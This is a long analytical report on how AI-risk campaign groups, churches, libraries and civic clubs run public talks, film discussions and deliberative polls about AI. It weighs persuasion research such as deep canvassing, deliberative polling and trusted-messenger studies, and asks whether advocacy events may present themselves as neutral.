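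Holding all the talks on one day gives local hosts a deadline and gives newspapers a national story. The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American non-profit that runs public workshops about AI, had tried something similar on 27 April 2025. Its *AI Safety Workshop Series* (2025) offered free 90-minute sessions in several cities and online, with a short talk, live demonstrations and a forecasting exercise.

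Humans in Control does not appear to have published how many AI Reality Check events took place or how many people attended. It asked people to register, using links tagged to show whether they came from a Facebook event or a local news site, so it should at least be able to count sign-ups. That count would probably overstate attendance, because people often sign up for free events and don't go.

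PauseAI UK wants its local groups to give "a standard talk designed to persuade people of the importance of AI risk", which they can repeat for different audiences in different venues. The talk is one of three core activities for a local group, along with lobbying politicians and getting people to protests. A standard talk lets new volunteers start without being experts, and the organisation can correct a mistake for every group at once. However, a speaker who knows only the script may struggle with questions from someone who knows the subject well.

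Talks are a core activity for PauseAI UK, although it leaves most public persuasion to others. When it describes how it might become a mass movement, it imagines volunteers regularly giving talks in their own communities, both to explain the risks and to recruit more volunteers. A talk that changes hardly anyone's mind would therefore still be worth giving if it brought in a few new volunteers.

PauseAI's wider guidance covers teach-ins. The term dates from 1965, when University of Michigan academics who opposed the Vietnam War lectured and argued about it through the night. In PauseAI's sample agenda, people mingle and then hear a four-part presentation on PauseAI, the risks of AI, the proposed treaty, and why contacting Congress matters. They then write letters, and the organiser invites them to get involved.

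The agenda includes no time for questions. An organiser could easily add some and probably should, because people who first heard of a treaty half an hour earlier are unlikely to write a sincere letter about it if their objections haven't been answered.

For speaking at another group's meeting, PauseAI recommends a fixed order:

1. The speaker explains who they are and why they personally decided to act.
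2. They describe the problem and connect it to what this audience cares about, such as automation for a trade union.
3. They give the solution, a global moratorium on the most advanced AI.
4. They explain the strategy, which is to win over the public and elected officials.
5. They say why it is urgent.
6. They ask people to do something soon, such as coming to a meeting next Saturday.

The order is sensible, but each step depends on the one before. Someone who accepts the problem but doubts the moratorium drops out at the third step, and the speaker has nothing else to offer them. Polls suggest there are many such people. In Quinnipiac's autumn survey, more people wanted AI companies to slow down than wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate their systems.

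A panel can also be a persuasive talk rather than a debate if its speakers agree. PauseAI advertised an evening at Newspeak House, a London venue for people who work on politics and technology, with the line "AI is harming you, but people are taking action." William Baird and David Wood each had twenty minutes on the programme before refreshments. PauseAI billed them as experts who would explain how their organisations had defended the public, and hoped the audience would "feel empowered to take action".

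### Open discussions

The University of Wisconsin-Green Bay planned a free screening of *The AI Doc* for 28 October 2026, without the usual panel. According to Insight on Business, guests would move to another room after the film for refreshments and unscripted conversation at small tables. The university invited people from local government, business, non-profits and technology so that its students and staff would not talk only to one another. "We're not putting any single expert or point of view at the center," said Paul Belanger, who directs the university's AI Think Tank.

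Small tables give far more people a chance to speak. In an hour, each person at a table of eight has about seven minutes, whereas most of the audience in a large hall never speaks. The university still planned to spread Think Tank members and other academics around the tables, and a professor at a table of eight can steer a conversation at least as easily as one on a stage. Everyone would also have just watched a feature film, much of it about how AI might go wrong, so the film-makers would have set the agenda even without speakers on a stage.

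Braver Angels, an American organisation that brings conservatives and liberals together to talk, saves time by asking people to watch the film at home beforehand. For its *Film Discussion on AI* (2025), members in north-central New Mexico chose *Her*, the 2013 drama about a lonely writer who falls in love with his AI operating system. They met for two hours on a Saturday afternoon in October to discuss whether emotional bonds between people and machines should have limits. The organisers noted that some viewers had seen the film as hopeful and others as a warning, and that choosing a film does not mean endorsing it.

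The suggested preparation leaned towards warning about the risks, though. The titles of both optional videos were about what could go wrong or how dangerous AI relationships are. The organisers probably didn't intend this, but what people watch first can easily bias a discussion.

Someone with strong views can also host an open discussion. Dony Christie, an organiser who has long worried about threats to humanity's survival, held a picnic in a San Francisco park chosen for its location between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a couple of dozen people came during the afternoon, from start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, called safety an engineering problem. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside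 OpenAI, strongly disagreed and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI. Matthew Khoriaty took a position between the two, favouring heavy regulation and legal liability for the companies.

There was no sign of an agreed conclusion or a petition at the picnic. But everyone the reporter spoke to felt a sense of urgency, and even Gunasekaran supported international cooperation to slow the race. They all thought something was wrong and were arguing about the remedy. This is a selection effect, since people who think the danger is imaginary rarely spend a Sunday discussing it. A more open format would not have brought in the missing opinions, because the people who held them weren't there.

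### Deliberative polls

Researchers who run deliberative events try to solve this problem by choosing the participants themselves. The best-known version is the deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. It usually works like this:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and survey their opinions.
2. Participants receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers from different sides check it beforehand.
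3. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator.
4. The groups put their questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. Researchers repeat the survey, and also survey a control group of similar people who did not take part.

The control group matters because opinions may change for other reasons, such as an alarming news story that week. If support for a law rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group, the best estimate is that the event added six points, not ten. Campaigners who ask for a show of hands before and after a talk have no control group, and their audience chose to come.

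*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a national poll of this kind on how to regulate AI, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in October 2025. The lab recruited 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, and compared the results with those of control groups. Participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people, not the generative systems behind chatbots. With only 52 people in the Colorado sample, percentages for Colorado have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the researchers could detect only large differences between Coloradans and everyone else.

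In two other polls, participants became more positive about AI after learning about or discussing it, though an AI-risk campaigner might expect the opposite. In one, participants considered whether governments should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, how to get people from welfare into work, and whether to grant prisoners parole. Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre for research on democracy and development, reports that participants became more supportive overall once they knew more about these uses. The researchers used a control group, so outside events are unlikely to explain the change. The Stanford lab ran the other poll in 2023 with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team. In it, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave, and became more optimistic about AI.

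Both results count against the simple idea that information about AI leads to alarm, but neither shows that people would worry less about superintelligence if they learned more about it. Parole decisions and chatbot behaviour are narrow subjects on which people can picture safeguards, and someone may welcome AI in a welfare office while wanting a treaty against systems that nobody can control. A campaign that sponsored a genuine deliberative poll would still have to accept that participants might end up disagreeing with it.

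The question put to participants also matters. In 2026 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened a forum on AI agents with companies including DoorDash and Microsoft. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, expects the discussions to "help ensure AI development remains aligned with societal values and expectations". A PauseAI member would object that this assumes development will continue and that the public is consulted only about its direction. A poll would test the campaigners' claims much better if people heard the best case for a pause, for tighter rules and for leaving companies alone, and then chose between them.

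### Whether conversation persuades better than a lecture

Many organisers believe that people change their minds through conversation rather than lectures. The best-known evidence that conversation can change minds comes from *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), by the American political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. The study followed a scandal in which *Science* retracted a celebrated paper on door-to-door canvassing after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found irregularities in its data.

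Broockman and Kalla recruited voters in the Miami area by post for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys. They then randomly assigned the voters to a doorstep conversation about either transgender people or, as a placebo, recycling. The 56 canvassers spoke to 501 people.

The conversation about transgender people lasted around ten minutes. Canvassers asked for the voter's opinion, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and invited the voter to describe a time someone had judged them for being different. They then asked whether that experience helped the voter see what transgender people face.

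The effect was large for such a short conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, voters' feelings towards transgender people were about ten points warmer than those of the placebo group, and the difference remained after three months. Voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing counterarguments.

The experiment showed that a conversation about one subject changed opinions on that subject more than a chat about recycling did, but it did not compare conversation with a lecture. Kalla and Broockman came closer to that comparison in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), which reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first experiment, some canvassers used only arguments about immigration. Others used the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with the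 voter without passing judgement. The arguments alone had no effect, but the conversations that included stories had an effect that lasted at least four months.

Conversation alone was therefore not enough. A campaigner who recites the case for a treaty to one person is still lecturing. The effect in the later study was also small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which is enough to move a person from the median opinion to about the 53rd percentile.

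Election campaigns give another reason for caution. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact, such as canvassing, has no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Contact long before election day sometimes worked, but the effect faded. Voters in a general election have usually heard the arguments already and have a party to guide them. AI has less of a partisan history, so opinions on it may be easier to change, including by later speakers who argue the opposite.

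The method is also harder to apply to some AI risks than to prejudice. The canvassers in Miami asked voters to put themselves in the place of people whom others treat badly. An event about workers who have lost their jobs or parents of children harmed by chatbots can naturally do the same. When the subject is a disaster that hasn't happened, it is less clear whose place a voter should imagine being in.

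The evidence about learning is firmer than the evidence about persuasion. Scott Freeman and colleagues (2014) compared ordinary lectures with more active teaching across 225 studies of science, engineering and mathematics courses. Students in the lecture courses were about one and a half times as likely to fail as those taught more actively. This is a good reason to let an audience discuss how an AI system works, but it doesn't show that discussion persuades people, since a student can pass an exam on an argument without believing it.

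*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that in group deliberations, the support people voiced for a proposal strongly predicted how the group's opinion later shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but new arguments did not strengthen it. This is a correlation, and a group that was already warming to a proposal might both praise it aloud and shift towards it. If the link is causal, though, who sits at each table matters a great deal, and a campaign could influence a supposedly open evening by seating one articulate supporter at each.

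An organiser could reasonably cut a forty-minute talk to fifteen minutes and use the remaining time for small-group discussion, starting with people's own experiences of AI. The evidence for this comes from other subjects and from canvassers who had practised the technique, so volunteers who learned it that morning probably won't shift views on AI risk by ten points.

### May a campaign call its event neutral?

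The AI Safety Awareness Project reports in its training slides for librarians, *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), that it has held more than 50 workshops for over 1,000 library patrons, or about 20 people at each. It summarises its approach as "Knowledge → Opinion → Voice" but doesn't specify which opinion it means.

Turnout varies widely. AI Safety Awareness Project's event listings for its workshop *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026) show 127 people at a branch library in Berkeley, 10 at Boston's Central Library and 4 at a make-up session in Washington, DC. These figures probably count sign-ups rather than attendance.

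The AI Safety Awareness Project promised that its workshop *Understanding AI* (2026), at a Seattle branch library, would "cut through the hype and the fear" and give "a clear, honest picture" of what AI can do. It planned to cover jobs, fake content, AI companions and present-day risks such as scams. The group billed *Where is AI in 2026 and Where Is It Going* (2026), at another library near Seattle, as a presentation followed by an open discussion, and neither description sounds like advocacy.

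The group, which also calls itself AI Safety Awareness Foundation, has a political aim. In an appeal for volunteers, it said that a better informed constituency is the first step towards more effective AI legislation, and that without proper safeguards AI will have a negative impact on most people. The notice for the Seattle workshop doesn't mention the legislative aim or the warning.

The group's defenders have several good arguments. Almost anyone who knows enough about AI to lead an evening on it has an opinion, so a rule against hosts with opinions would leave libraries with hosts who know little. Christie's picnic shows that a worried organiser can let people disagree. Under American tax rules, a charity may advocate a position and still count as educational, as long as it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for people to reach their own conclusions. Humans in Control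 relies on charitable status for its presentations. Giving every view equal time can also mislead if the evidence is much stronger on one side.

The best argument against calling a persuasive event neutral is about consent. When people know that someone wants to persuade them, they are a little more sceptical, look for what the speaker has left out, and are less willing to share their email address. An organiser who calls the event neutral takes that protection away, which is unfair even if everything the audience hears is true.

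A speaker from the AI Safety Awareness Project was due to explain what AI does well and badly in WebJunction's online session for librarians, *Where is AI in 2026, and Where is it Going?* (2026), with AI safety as a significant part of the presentation. The slides, which WebJunction published, list loss-of-control scenarios among the problems AI could bring. They also include an exercise in which people guess the answer to a question about the future and then see the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on events. One question is whether an AI system will scam someone before 2030 without being explicitly instructed to, and the market odds shown are 99%.

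The exercise is honest and probably memorable, but the speaker can shape the audience's conclusions just by choosing the questions. Anyone who guessed 40% here learns that they underestimated the danger, but they could just as easily learn the opposite from a question about a popular fear to which the market assigns a low probability.

Libraries have their own interest in how an event is labelled, because people trust them to be impartial. In October 2025 Seattle Public Library's *Understanding AI for Older Adults* (2025) announced a workshop series "in partnership with" the AI Safety Awareness Project. The notice for the group's 2026 workshop at the Seattle branch, however, states that the library is not hosting, sponsoring or endorsing it. Libraries commonly require such a statement from any outside group that books a room, and the earlier series was the library's own programme, so the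 change does not indicate a falling-out. But a visitor will see the same room and perhaps the same slides at both.

Some organisers make a weaker claim than neutrality. The promoters of *The People's AI Townhall* offered "real dialogue", but the same notice called the event the people's townhall and "not Big AI's". Readers could tell which side the organisers were on and judge how much dialogue to expect. PauseAI's sample email to college professors is more questionable. It describes the group as promoting policies against "dangerous and unethical misuses" of AI and offers students educational events, but doesn't mention the group's goal of a moratorium. PauseAI's sample message to climate groups states that goal in its opening paragraph. The group's name strongly hints at the goal, but professors deserve the same candour because they are deciding whether to pass something on to their students.

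How a group measures success can also suggest whether its events are meant for discussion or campaigning. In a funding application for its student programme, Humans in Control lists "educational presentations" among the likely activities and proposes to count active volunteers, trained leaders, new chapters, and representatives contacted and moved. These measures are reasonable for a campaign, but a group running neutral discussions would have no reason to judge an evening by how many volunteers it produced.

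On balance, a campaign may host an open discussion, but it should say who it is and what it wants. If it plans to ask the audience to take action, it should say so in the invitation or leave the request out of the evening. It should call an event "neutral" only if someone who disagrees with the campaign has helped to choose the material and has an equal chance to speak. AI Reality Check already meets this standard, because Humans in Control openly advertised it as a campaign talk with actions to take. The AI Safety Awareness Project would need to state in its notices what legislation it hopes for, and ask the audience a few forecasting questions whose answers might reassure them.

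## Churches, businesses and civic groups as hosts

A campaign that builds its own audience has to book a room, advertise, and hope that strangers turn up. A congregation or a Rotary club already has a room, a regular meeting and members who know one another. It may also have a trusted messenger, someone the audience already believes, such as a pastor or a local employer. Campaigners would like to use all of these, but members who trust their pastor may not trust a campaigner the pastor invites.

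### Bloc recruitment

In bloc recruitment, members of an existing group join a cause together instead of one at a time. The sociologist Anthony Oberschall described it in the 1970s. The classic case is the American civil rights movement. Aldon Morris's *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984) explains how much the movement owed to Black churches in the South.

In December 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat on a bus. Local activists called the city's Black ministers, who agreed to support a boycott and announced it from their pulpits that Sunday. Their congregations filled the mass meetings, gave money and helped to run car pools for more than a year. The organisers reached thousands of people through a few dozen phone calls. Morris stresses that congregations paid their own ministers, so white employers could not sack them for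 speaking out.

AI campaigners lack some advantages that the Montgomery organisers had. Black worshippers who took the bus already knew the grievance, and a whole congregation could join the boycott together on Monday morning. A churchgoer today may have lost work to AI, but nobody has yet experienced superintelligence, and a congregation can't start on an international treaty by itself. Many Black ministers kept their churches out of even the civil rights movement.

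A host can also offer much less than its members' commitment. A church that lets PauseAI use its hall gives the campaign a free room, and if the pastor puts a campaigner on the church's own programme, the campaign also gets an audience. Bloc recruitment happens only if the members then decide to take up the cause as a church, and AI events in churches seem to fall well short of that.

### What churches have hosted

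First Presbyterian Church of Berkeley, California, included *The AI Doc* in its autumn 2026 programme. New College Berkeley's *Faith & Film "The AI Doc"* (2026) advertised a free screening, followed by dinner and a talk by the theologian Hanna Reichel, who would compare the apparent omniscience of AI with the church's long-held ideas about the omniscience of God. The screening was part of a monthly series whose September film was *The Lives of Others*, about the East German secret police. The series therefore had an audience used to staying to discuss a difficult film, which few campaign groups can offer. The notice described a conversation about holding "both hope and caution" and did not mention a letter to write or a group to join.

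Anona church in Florida chose a shorter film than *The AI Doc*, which leaves only a quarter of an hour for discussion in a two-hour booking. Anona's *AI Documentary, Discussion, & Desserts* advertised a half-hour documentary on Sunday 4 October, followed by 60 to 75 minutes of facilitated conversation. The documentary covered AI, the workforce and the future of higher education, and the church invited everyone of high-school age or older. These topics matter to a seventeen-year-old deciding whether to pay for a degree, but they have little to do with losing control of AI. In May, a University of Minnesota academic spoke about ethics to the adult forum of a Methodist church, in a talk that the university's *Faith Forum* (2026) lists as "Artificial Intelligence and Human Values".

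These look like the churches' own events, and no AI-risk group appears among the hosts. Campaigners recommend churches as venues, and PauseAI lists them among places that lend rooms cheaply, but campaigners have published very few reports of screenings or talks in churches or firms. Humans in Control does not appear to have described any, although some of its volunteers may have spoken in churches on 14 November without anyone writing it up.

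A church body can also turn a campaigner's warning about superintelligence into advice on church communications. In September 2025 the Illinois Baptist State Association (IBSA) held a session on the views of Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who says people have built something smarter than themselves and released it. The talking points in IBSA's *Mo Gawdat AI Breakout Talk* (2025) open with that claim, but explain that the coming "hell" means job losses, inequality and mental health crises, not robots. They then urge churches to attend to their digital presence and security without delay, and to show empathy in their websites, emails and livestreams.

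Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church of about 150 people in South Carolina, takes the danger more seriously. Mint's *AI has a god problem*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal column, reports that he told his congregation "AI wants to be God" and connected AI surveillance to the Book of Revelation. He has preached for about fifty years and hears more anxiety about AI than he ever heard about wars or the economy. Yet he agrees with President Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He expects the rapture and worries mainly about people who aren't ready for it.

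Hutchinson's congregation of 150 would probably produce fewer recruits than a campaigner might hope, because people who believe that God has planned a catastrophe have less reason to lobby against it. Climate campaigners have faced the same difficulty. In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) cite a 2014 survey in which 77% of evangelical Protestants attributed natural disasters to the biblical end times and only 49% blamed climate change. Other Christians read the same scriptures as a command to look after the world, so speakers need to know which view their host church holds.

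People in religious settings sometimes discuss extinction without treating it as the end times. In the UK, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* asked in September 2026 what Christians should make of the possibility of AI ending humanity. The newspaper was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic researcher's claim that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above ten per cent. Both the researcher and the attack had been in the general news, so the newspaper didn't need a campaign group to tell it about them.

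### What religious leaders have asked for

On 21 May 2025, a group of American evangelicals and other Christians sent President Trump an open letter that explicitly raised concerns about losing control of AI. Its leading signatories were Johnnie Moore, a minister who also founded a public relations firm, and Samuel Rodriguez, who had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. The signatories wanted AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They also warned of mass unemployment and of a world in which people no longer need to work.

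But the signatories asked for an advisory council, including people of faith, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They didn't ask for a pause. They wrote that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, and that America must win the AI race because "There is no alternative." A PauseAI member would say that this race will produce the uncontrollable machines the signatories oppose. The signatories might reply that a president who talks constantly about beating China would have ignored a letter asking him to stop.

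Fox News counted 18 signatories at the launch. The letter stayed open to new signatures, and the Future of Life Institute's site lists 32, including a retired Church of England vicar and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father". The head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, also signed, and his signature presumably carries more weight in Washington than the total number of signatories. But a denominational leader can sign a letter without any of his churches discussing it, so the signatures don't show that congregations have become involved.

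Catholic campaigners have gone further than the evangelicals. In September 2025 a working group at the Vatican, led by the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, appealed to Pope Leo XIV to support a ban on developing superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists the institute's president, Max Tegmark, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the participants. It would be wrong for campaigners to present the appeal as the Pope's own position, because it was a request to him.

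Leo's main themes have been dignity and work. He took his name partly because Leo XIII was pope during the Industrial Revolution. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes his early concern for "human dignity, justice and labor". In May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) about AI. Sol's *Conscientious AI objectors* (2026) says he drew on *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers. The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself* quotes a passage in which Leo argues that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and lack a moral conscience. Mint reports that he also compared the pursuit of AI to the Tower of Babel and warned against treating other people as a means.

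Someone worried about superintelligence could use these ideas. Babel is a story about overreach, and a machine's lack of a conscience is a good reason not to put it in charge. But the same ideas also support measures short of a ban. If the problem is that AI reduces people to a means, then protecting workers and refusing to let software make certain decisions would address much of it, even if companies kept building more powerful systems.

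Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, also began with human dignity. In 2019 the denomination's policy arm promoted an evangelical statement on AI. Its president, Russell Moore (not the Moore who wrote to Trump), said in a news release quoted by Christianity Today (2019) that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. He wanted Christians to insist that AI be used in ways that respect people as created in the image of God. In 2023 the denomination's annual meeting passed a resolution that put human dignity at the centre of AI ethics and asked government and industry to develop and regulate the technology with care. By June 2026 the focus was more practical. *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings* (Waggoner, 2026) reports a statement to help pastors and ministers apply AI in their work.

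Faith leaders have also lobbied Congress on narrower questions. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* describes two efforts from late 2025. In one, 43 faith leaders urged Congress not to override state AI laws. In the other, a coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals asked the House of Representatives to rein in AI chatbots. Neither request depended on anyone believing in superintelligence. Both efforts resemble ordinary political organising more than the letter to Trump does, because legislators could vote for what the leaders asked for.

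### The Future of Life Institute's religious outreach

The Future of Life Institute, a funder that helped to found the modern campaign against superintelligence, now has a staff member who leads its work with religions. Its reasons for this work also support bloc recruitment. It says that about 84% of the world's people belong to a traditional religion, and that religions have "unmatched experience and reach in organising communities".

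Its staff have mostly met religious leaders. They took part in a meeting of Nigerian Christians and Muslims in Abuja in 2024 and a two-day consultation for 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi in 2025. With the Institute's support, two American organisations also began preparing materials on AI for pastors, imams and religious teachers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

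In 2026 the Future of Life Institute added a grant programme. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered $30,000 to $300,000 per project and up to $1.5 million in total. The institute wanted results within a year and required applicants to propose "red lines" that AI developers must not cross, though each religious group could choose its own. Grantees could not spend the money on lobbying. The suggested themes included human extinction, job losses, religious freedom, and chatbots that exploit lonely people.

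The programme's archive lists 16 projects. One will run small-group sessions about AI's capabilities and risks in American evangelical churches, and another will offer monthly online sessions to Presbyterian and other Christian clergy and congregations. Most of the others are for scholars, conferences, declarations or the training of leaders. Staff at Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will write a curriculum to help pastors understand the dangers of AI companions. The Institute seems to expect leaders to pass the message on to their congregations, and the small-group project should give the best evidence of whether ordinary members take it up.

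Many pastors would welcome help with AI. Barna Group, which researches American Christianity, surveyed 442 Protestant pastors in December 2025, and only about 12% felt equipped to guide people on AI, according to Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*. In the same survey, 94% thought churches should offer some guidance, but 79% said their own church had none, not even informally, according to Christian Today's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds*. The pastors had in mind guidance on using AI, for example to write sermons, so a campaigner's talk on extinction would not meet that need.

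Campaigners also face competition from Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches and worked with Barna on this research. The president of Gloo's AI arm said in Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?* that Christians should help to shape AI rather than watch from the sidelines. Many churchgoers may find that invitation more appealing than a warning. Barna found that 44% of practising Christians often use AI in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all American adults.

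Some critics think the outreach is insincere. *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, published in The Dossier, a hostile and openly partisan newsletter, says the Future of Life Institute pays religious groups to "launder their agenda through the pulpit". It points out that the Institute's representatives gave the evangelicals' letter to journalists, and that Tegmark shared a stage with Johnnie Moore at a conference the Institute sponsored. It claims that the different theological arguments are all ways of promoting a single policy.

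The facts about the grants and the letter are right. Perrigo also reported who distributed the letter, and the Institute advertises its grants. The conclusion that religious leaders are merely repeating their funder's views is much weaker. The Institute is unlikely to have dictated the evangelicals' letter, because the letter's demand to win the AI race undermines the Institute's own campaign. Russell Moore was losing sleep over AI in 2019, long before any of these grants. People in a small-group session may still reasonably want to know who paid for it, and the pastor should tell them at the start.

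### Rotary clubs, employers and libraries

Rotary clubs bring together local business owners and professionals who want to help their town. Many meet weekly and need a speaker each time, so organisers may welcome a volunteer with a twenty-minute talk on AI.

In April 2026 the Boone Sunrise Rotary Club in North Carolina paid for a free showing of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, apparently without a campaign group asking it to. In the 1970 thriller, a computer built to defend the United States starts making its own decisions. A computer scientist and the head of an English department, both from the local university, were to lead a discussion afterwards. High Country Press' *Boone Sunrise Rotary Invites the Public to a Free Viewing* (2026) announced the screening as the first of two events that would use science fiction to help people think about AI without reading technical manuals. An old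 thriller suits a nervous host because it raises the question of losing control of AI while letting everyone treat the story as fiction.

Other talks for Rotary members are about using AI sensibly. In notes on one, Hazleton argues that the real risk is people deferring to AI, not AI replacing people. He found that Rotary's Four-Way Test, whose questions include whether something is true and fair to all concerned, suited the subject well. A speaker on AI risk could also use the test to ask whether it is fair for a few companies to risk everyone's future, though Hazleton did not.

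Employers have a more direct conflict of interest. A company that has paid for AI tools wants its staff to use them, and a manager who believes competitors are saving time with AI would rather host a training session than a talk on why the technology should stop. Typical training slides, made for MSBO, Michigan's association of school business officials, include a promise that AI will multiply what a professional can do by ten and a list of tools to try today. The warnings are that AI makes things up, that staff must never enter personal data, and that an injured party would sue the user and not OpenAI. These warnings are useful, but they concern risks to the employer. Local chambers of commerce probably have similar preferences, because their members pay dues for help running their businesses.

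Staff at a workplace event are also less free than people in a library. They may not want to criticise AI in front of the manager who bought it, and they can't easily walk out. Sol writes that since the Pope's encyclical, human resources departments at some American employers have been preparing for workers who ask, on religious grounds, to be excused from using AI. An employer expecting such requests has another reason to keep a moral argument about AI out of the lunch-hour talk.

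A host concerned mainly with work will sometimes accept a little material on catastrophe as part of a more practical presentation. In June 2026 the AI Safety Awareness Project showed Hawaii's state workforce council much the same slides it had prepared for librarians, including the line about loss of control. That is the danger campaigners care about most, but a single line can't have told the council much about it. A campaign that wants more time for the subject should look for hosts and sponsors with no stake in AI, like the estate agent who paid for the showing of *The AI Doc* in Rhode Island.

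Libraries have no financial interest in selling AI, and some now design their own events about it. In November 2026 the public library in Eugene, Oregon, ran a workshop on how to opt out of AI. Heffron (2026), in *Eugene library holds workshop to educate public on how to opt out*, describes it as an attempt to give people agency over their use of AI. Designing its own workshop lets a library avoid the problem of an outside group bringing in undisclosed aims. But this workshop treats AI as a personal choice, and someone who learns to switch off the AI features on their phone may be satisfied without having done anything about what the companies build next.

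### Whether a trusted messenger changes minds

The usual claim is that people who would dismiss a campaigner will listen to a member of their own community. Nobody seems to have tested this properly for AI risk. The best evidence comes from climate change, where researchers have studied a pope's encyclical and an evangelical scientist's lectures, with conflicting results.

Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, which called action on climate change a moral duty, on 18 June 2015. Li and colleagues analysed 2,755 telephone interviews with Americans, about half from the week before publication and half from the two weeks after. The sample included extra Catholics so that the researchers could study them separately. They compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not. If a trusted messenger can overcome political loyalties, conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical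 should have been more concerned about the climate than those who had not.

Liberals who had heard of Pope Francis's encyclical were more worried about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less worried than other conservatives. The pattern was the same among Catholics. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also found the Pope less credible on climate change. When their church and their political allies disagreed, they seem to have kept their opinion and trusted the Pope less. A later analysis from the same research centre, summarised by Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), concluded that people's acceptance of the encyclical's message depended on how credible they found Francis, which their ideology could raise or lower.

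It is safer to conclude that the Pope failed to win conservatives over than that he drove them away. Li and colleagues say the encyclical backfired, but their evidence for that is thin. The differences were small, and people with strong opinions about the climate may have been more likely to notice the news, in which case the encyclical did not polarise anyone. To check, the researchers looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the encyclical. The 175 who learned of it between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised, though the researchers warn that this group may be too small to reveal a small effect.

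Most Catholics also didn't hear the message from anyone they knew. Li and colleagues cite a survey from that July in which 40% of American Catholics were aware of the encyclical and only 23% of those, or about one Catholic in eleven, had heard about it at Mass. The rest of those who knew of it had heard elsewhere, and commentators in the conservative media were attacking it. The study is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a famous leader amid partisan news coverage than of how they respond to a parish priest who has an hour to explain his message.

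The lectures of Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian, come closer to the parish priest. The first study, *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (Webb and Hayhoe, 2017), compared students at Houghton College in New York State who attended her lecture live, watched a recording, or watched a recording without the part that corrects common misconceptions. Acceptance of climate science rose in all three groups, and the increases did not differ significantly. Skeptical Science notes that about half the students described themselves as conservatives and Republicans.

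The second study, *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* by Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb, used the recording at three evangelical colleges in New York, Texas and Canada. Students answered a survey before and after watching the lecture. The largest change came at Dallas Baptist University, the most conservative of the three, where the share who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87%, according to Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019). When the Dallas students took the survey again a month later, most of the gains were still there.

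A 36-point rise is enormous for persuasion research, and there are reasons to discount it. Students who have just watched a lecture at their own college know which answers the researchers hope for, and the lead author, Doug Hayhoe, is the lecturer's father. An article in The Christian Post objected that the students had heard only one side. This is true of the study and of most campaign talks, but people outside a lecture hall soon hear the other side.

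The study can't show that the messenger matters more than the message, because every student heard the same speaker. To test whether it mattered that Hayhoe is an evangelical, the researchers would have needed other students to hear the same lecture from someone who isn't. They varied the content instead. Some students saw a longer version that put the science in a Christian framework, and it made no apparent difference. Climate campaigners have nevertheless treated the study as proof that the messenger matters more. ecoAmerica's *Trusted Messengers, Trusted Messages* says that, according to the research, the issue with climate change is the delivery and not the message.

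Based on that result, Doug Hayhoe suggests that a good speaker who isn't known to be an evangelical might do just as well if a church or Christian college hosts the talk, because the host has vouched for the speaker. If he is right, an introduction from the local pastor would be enough, and an AI campaigner wouldn't need to quote scripture or recruit a famous pastor. But this is his guess about why the Christian version did no better. Clear facts from a likeable expert might have persuaded these students anywhere.

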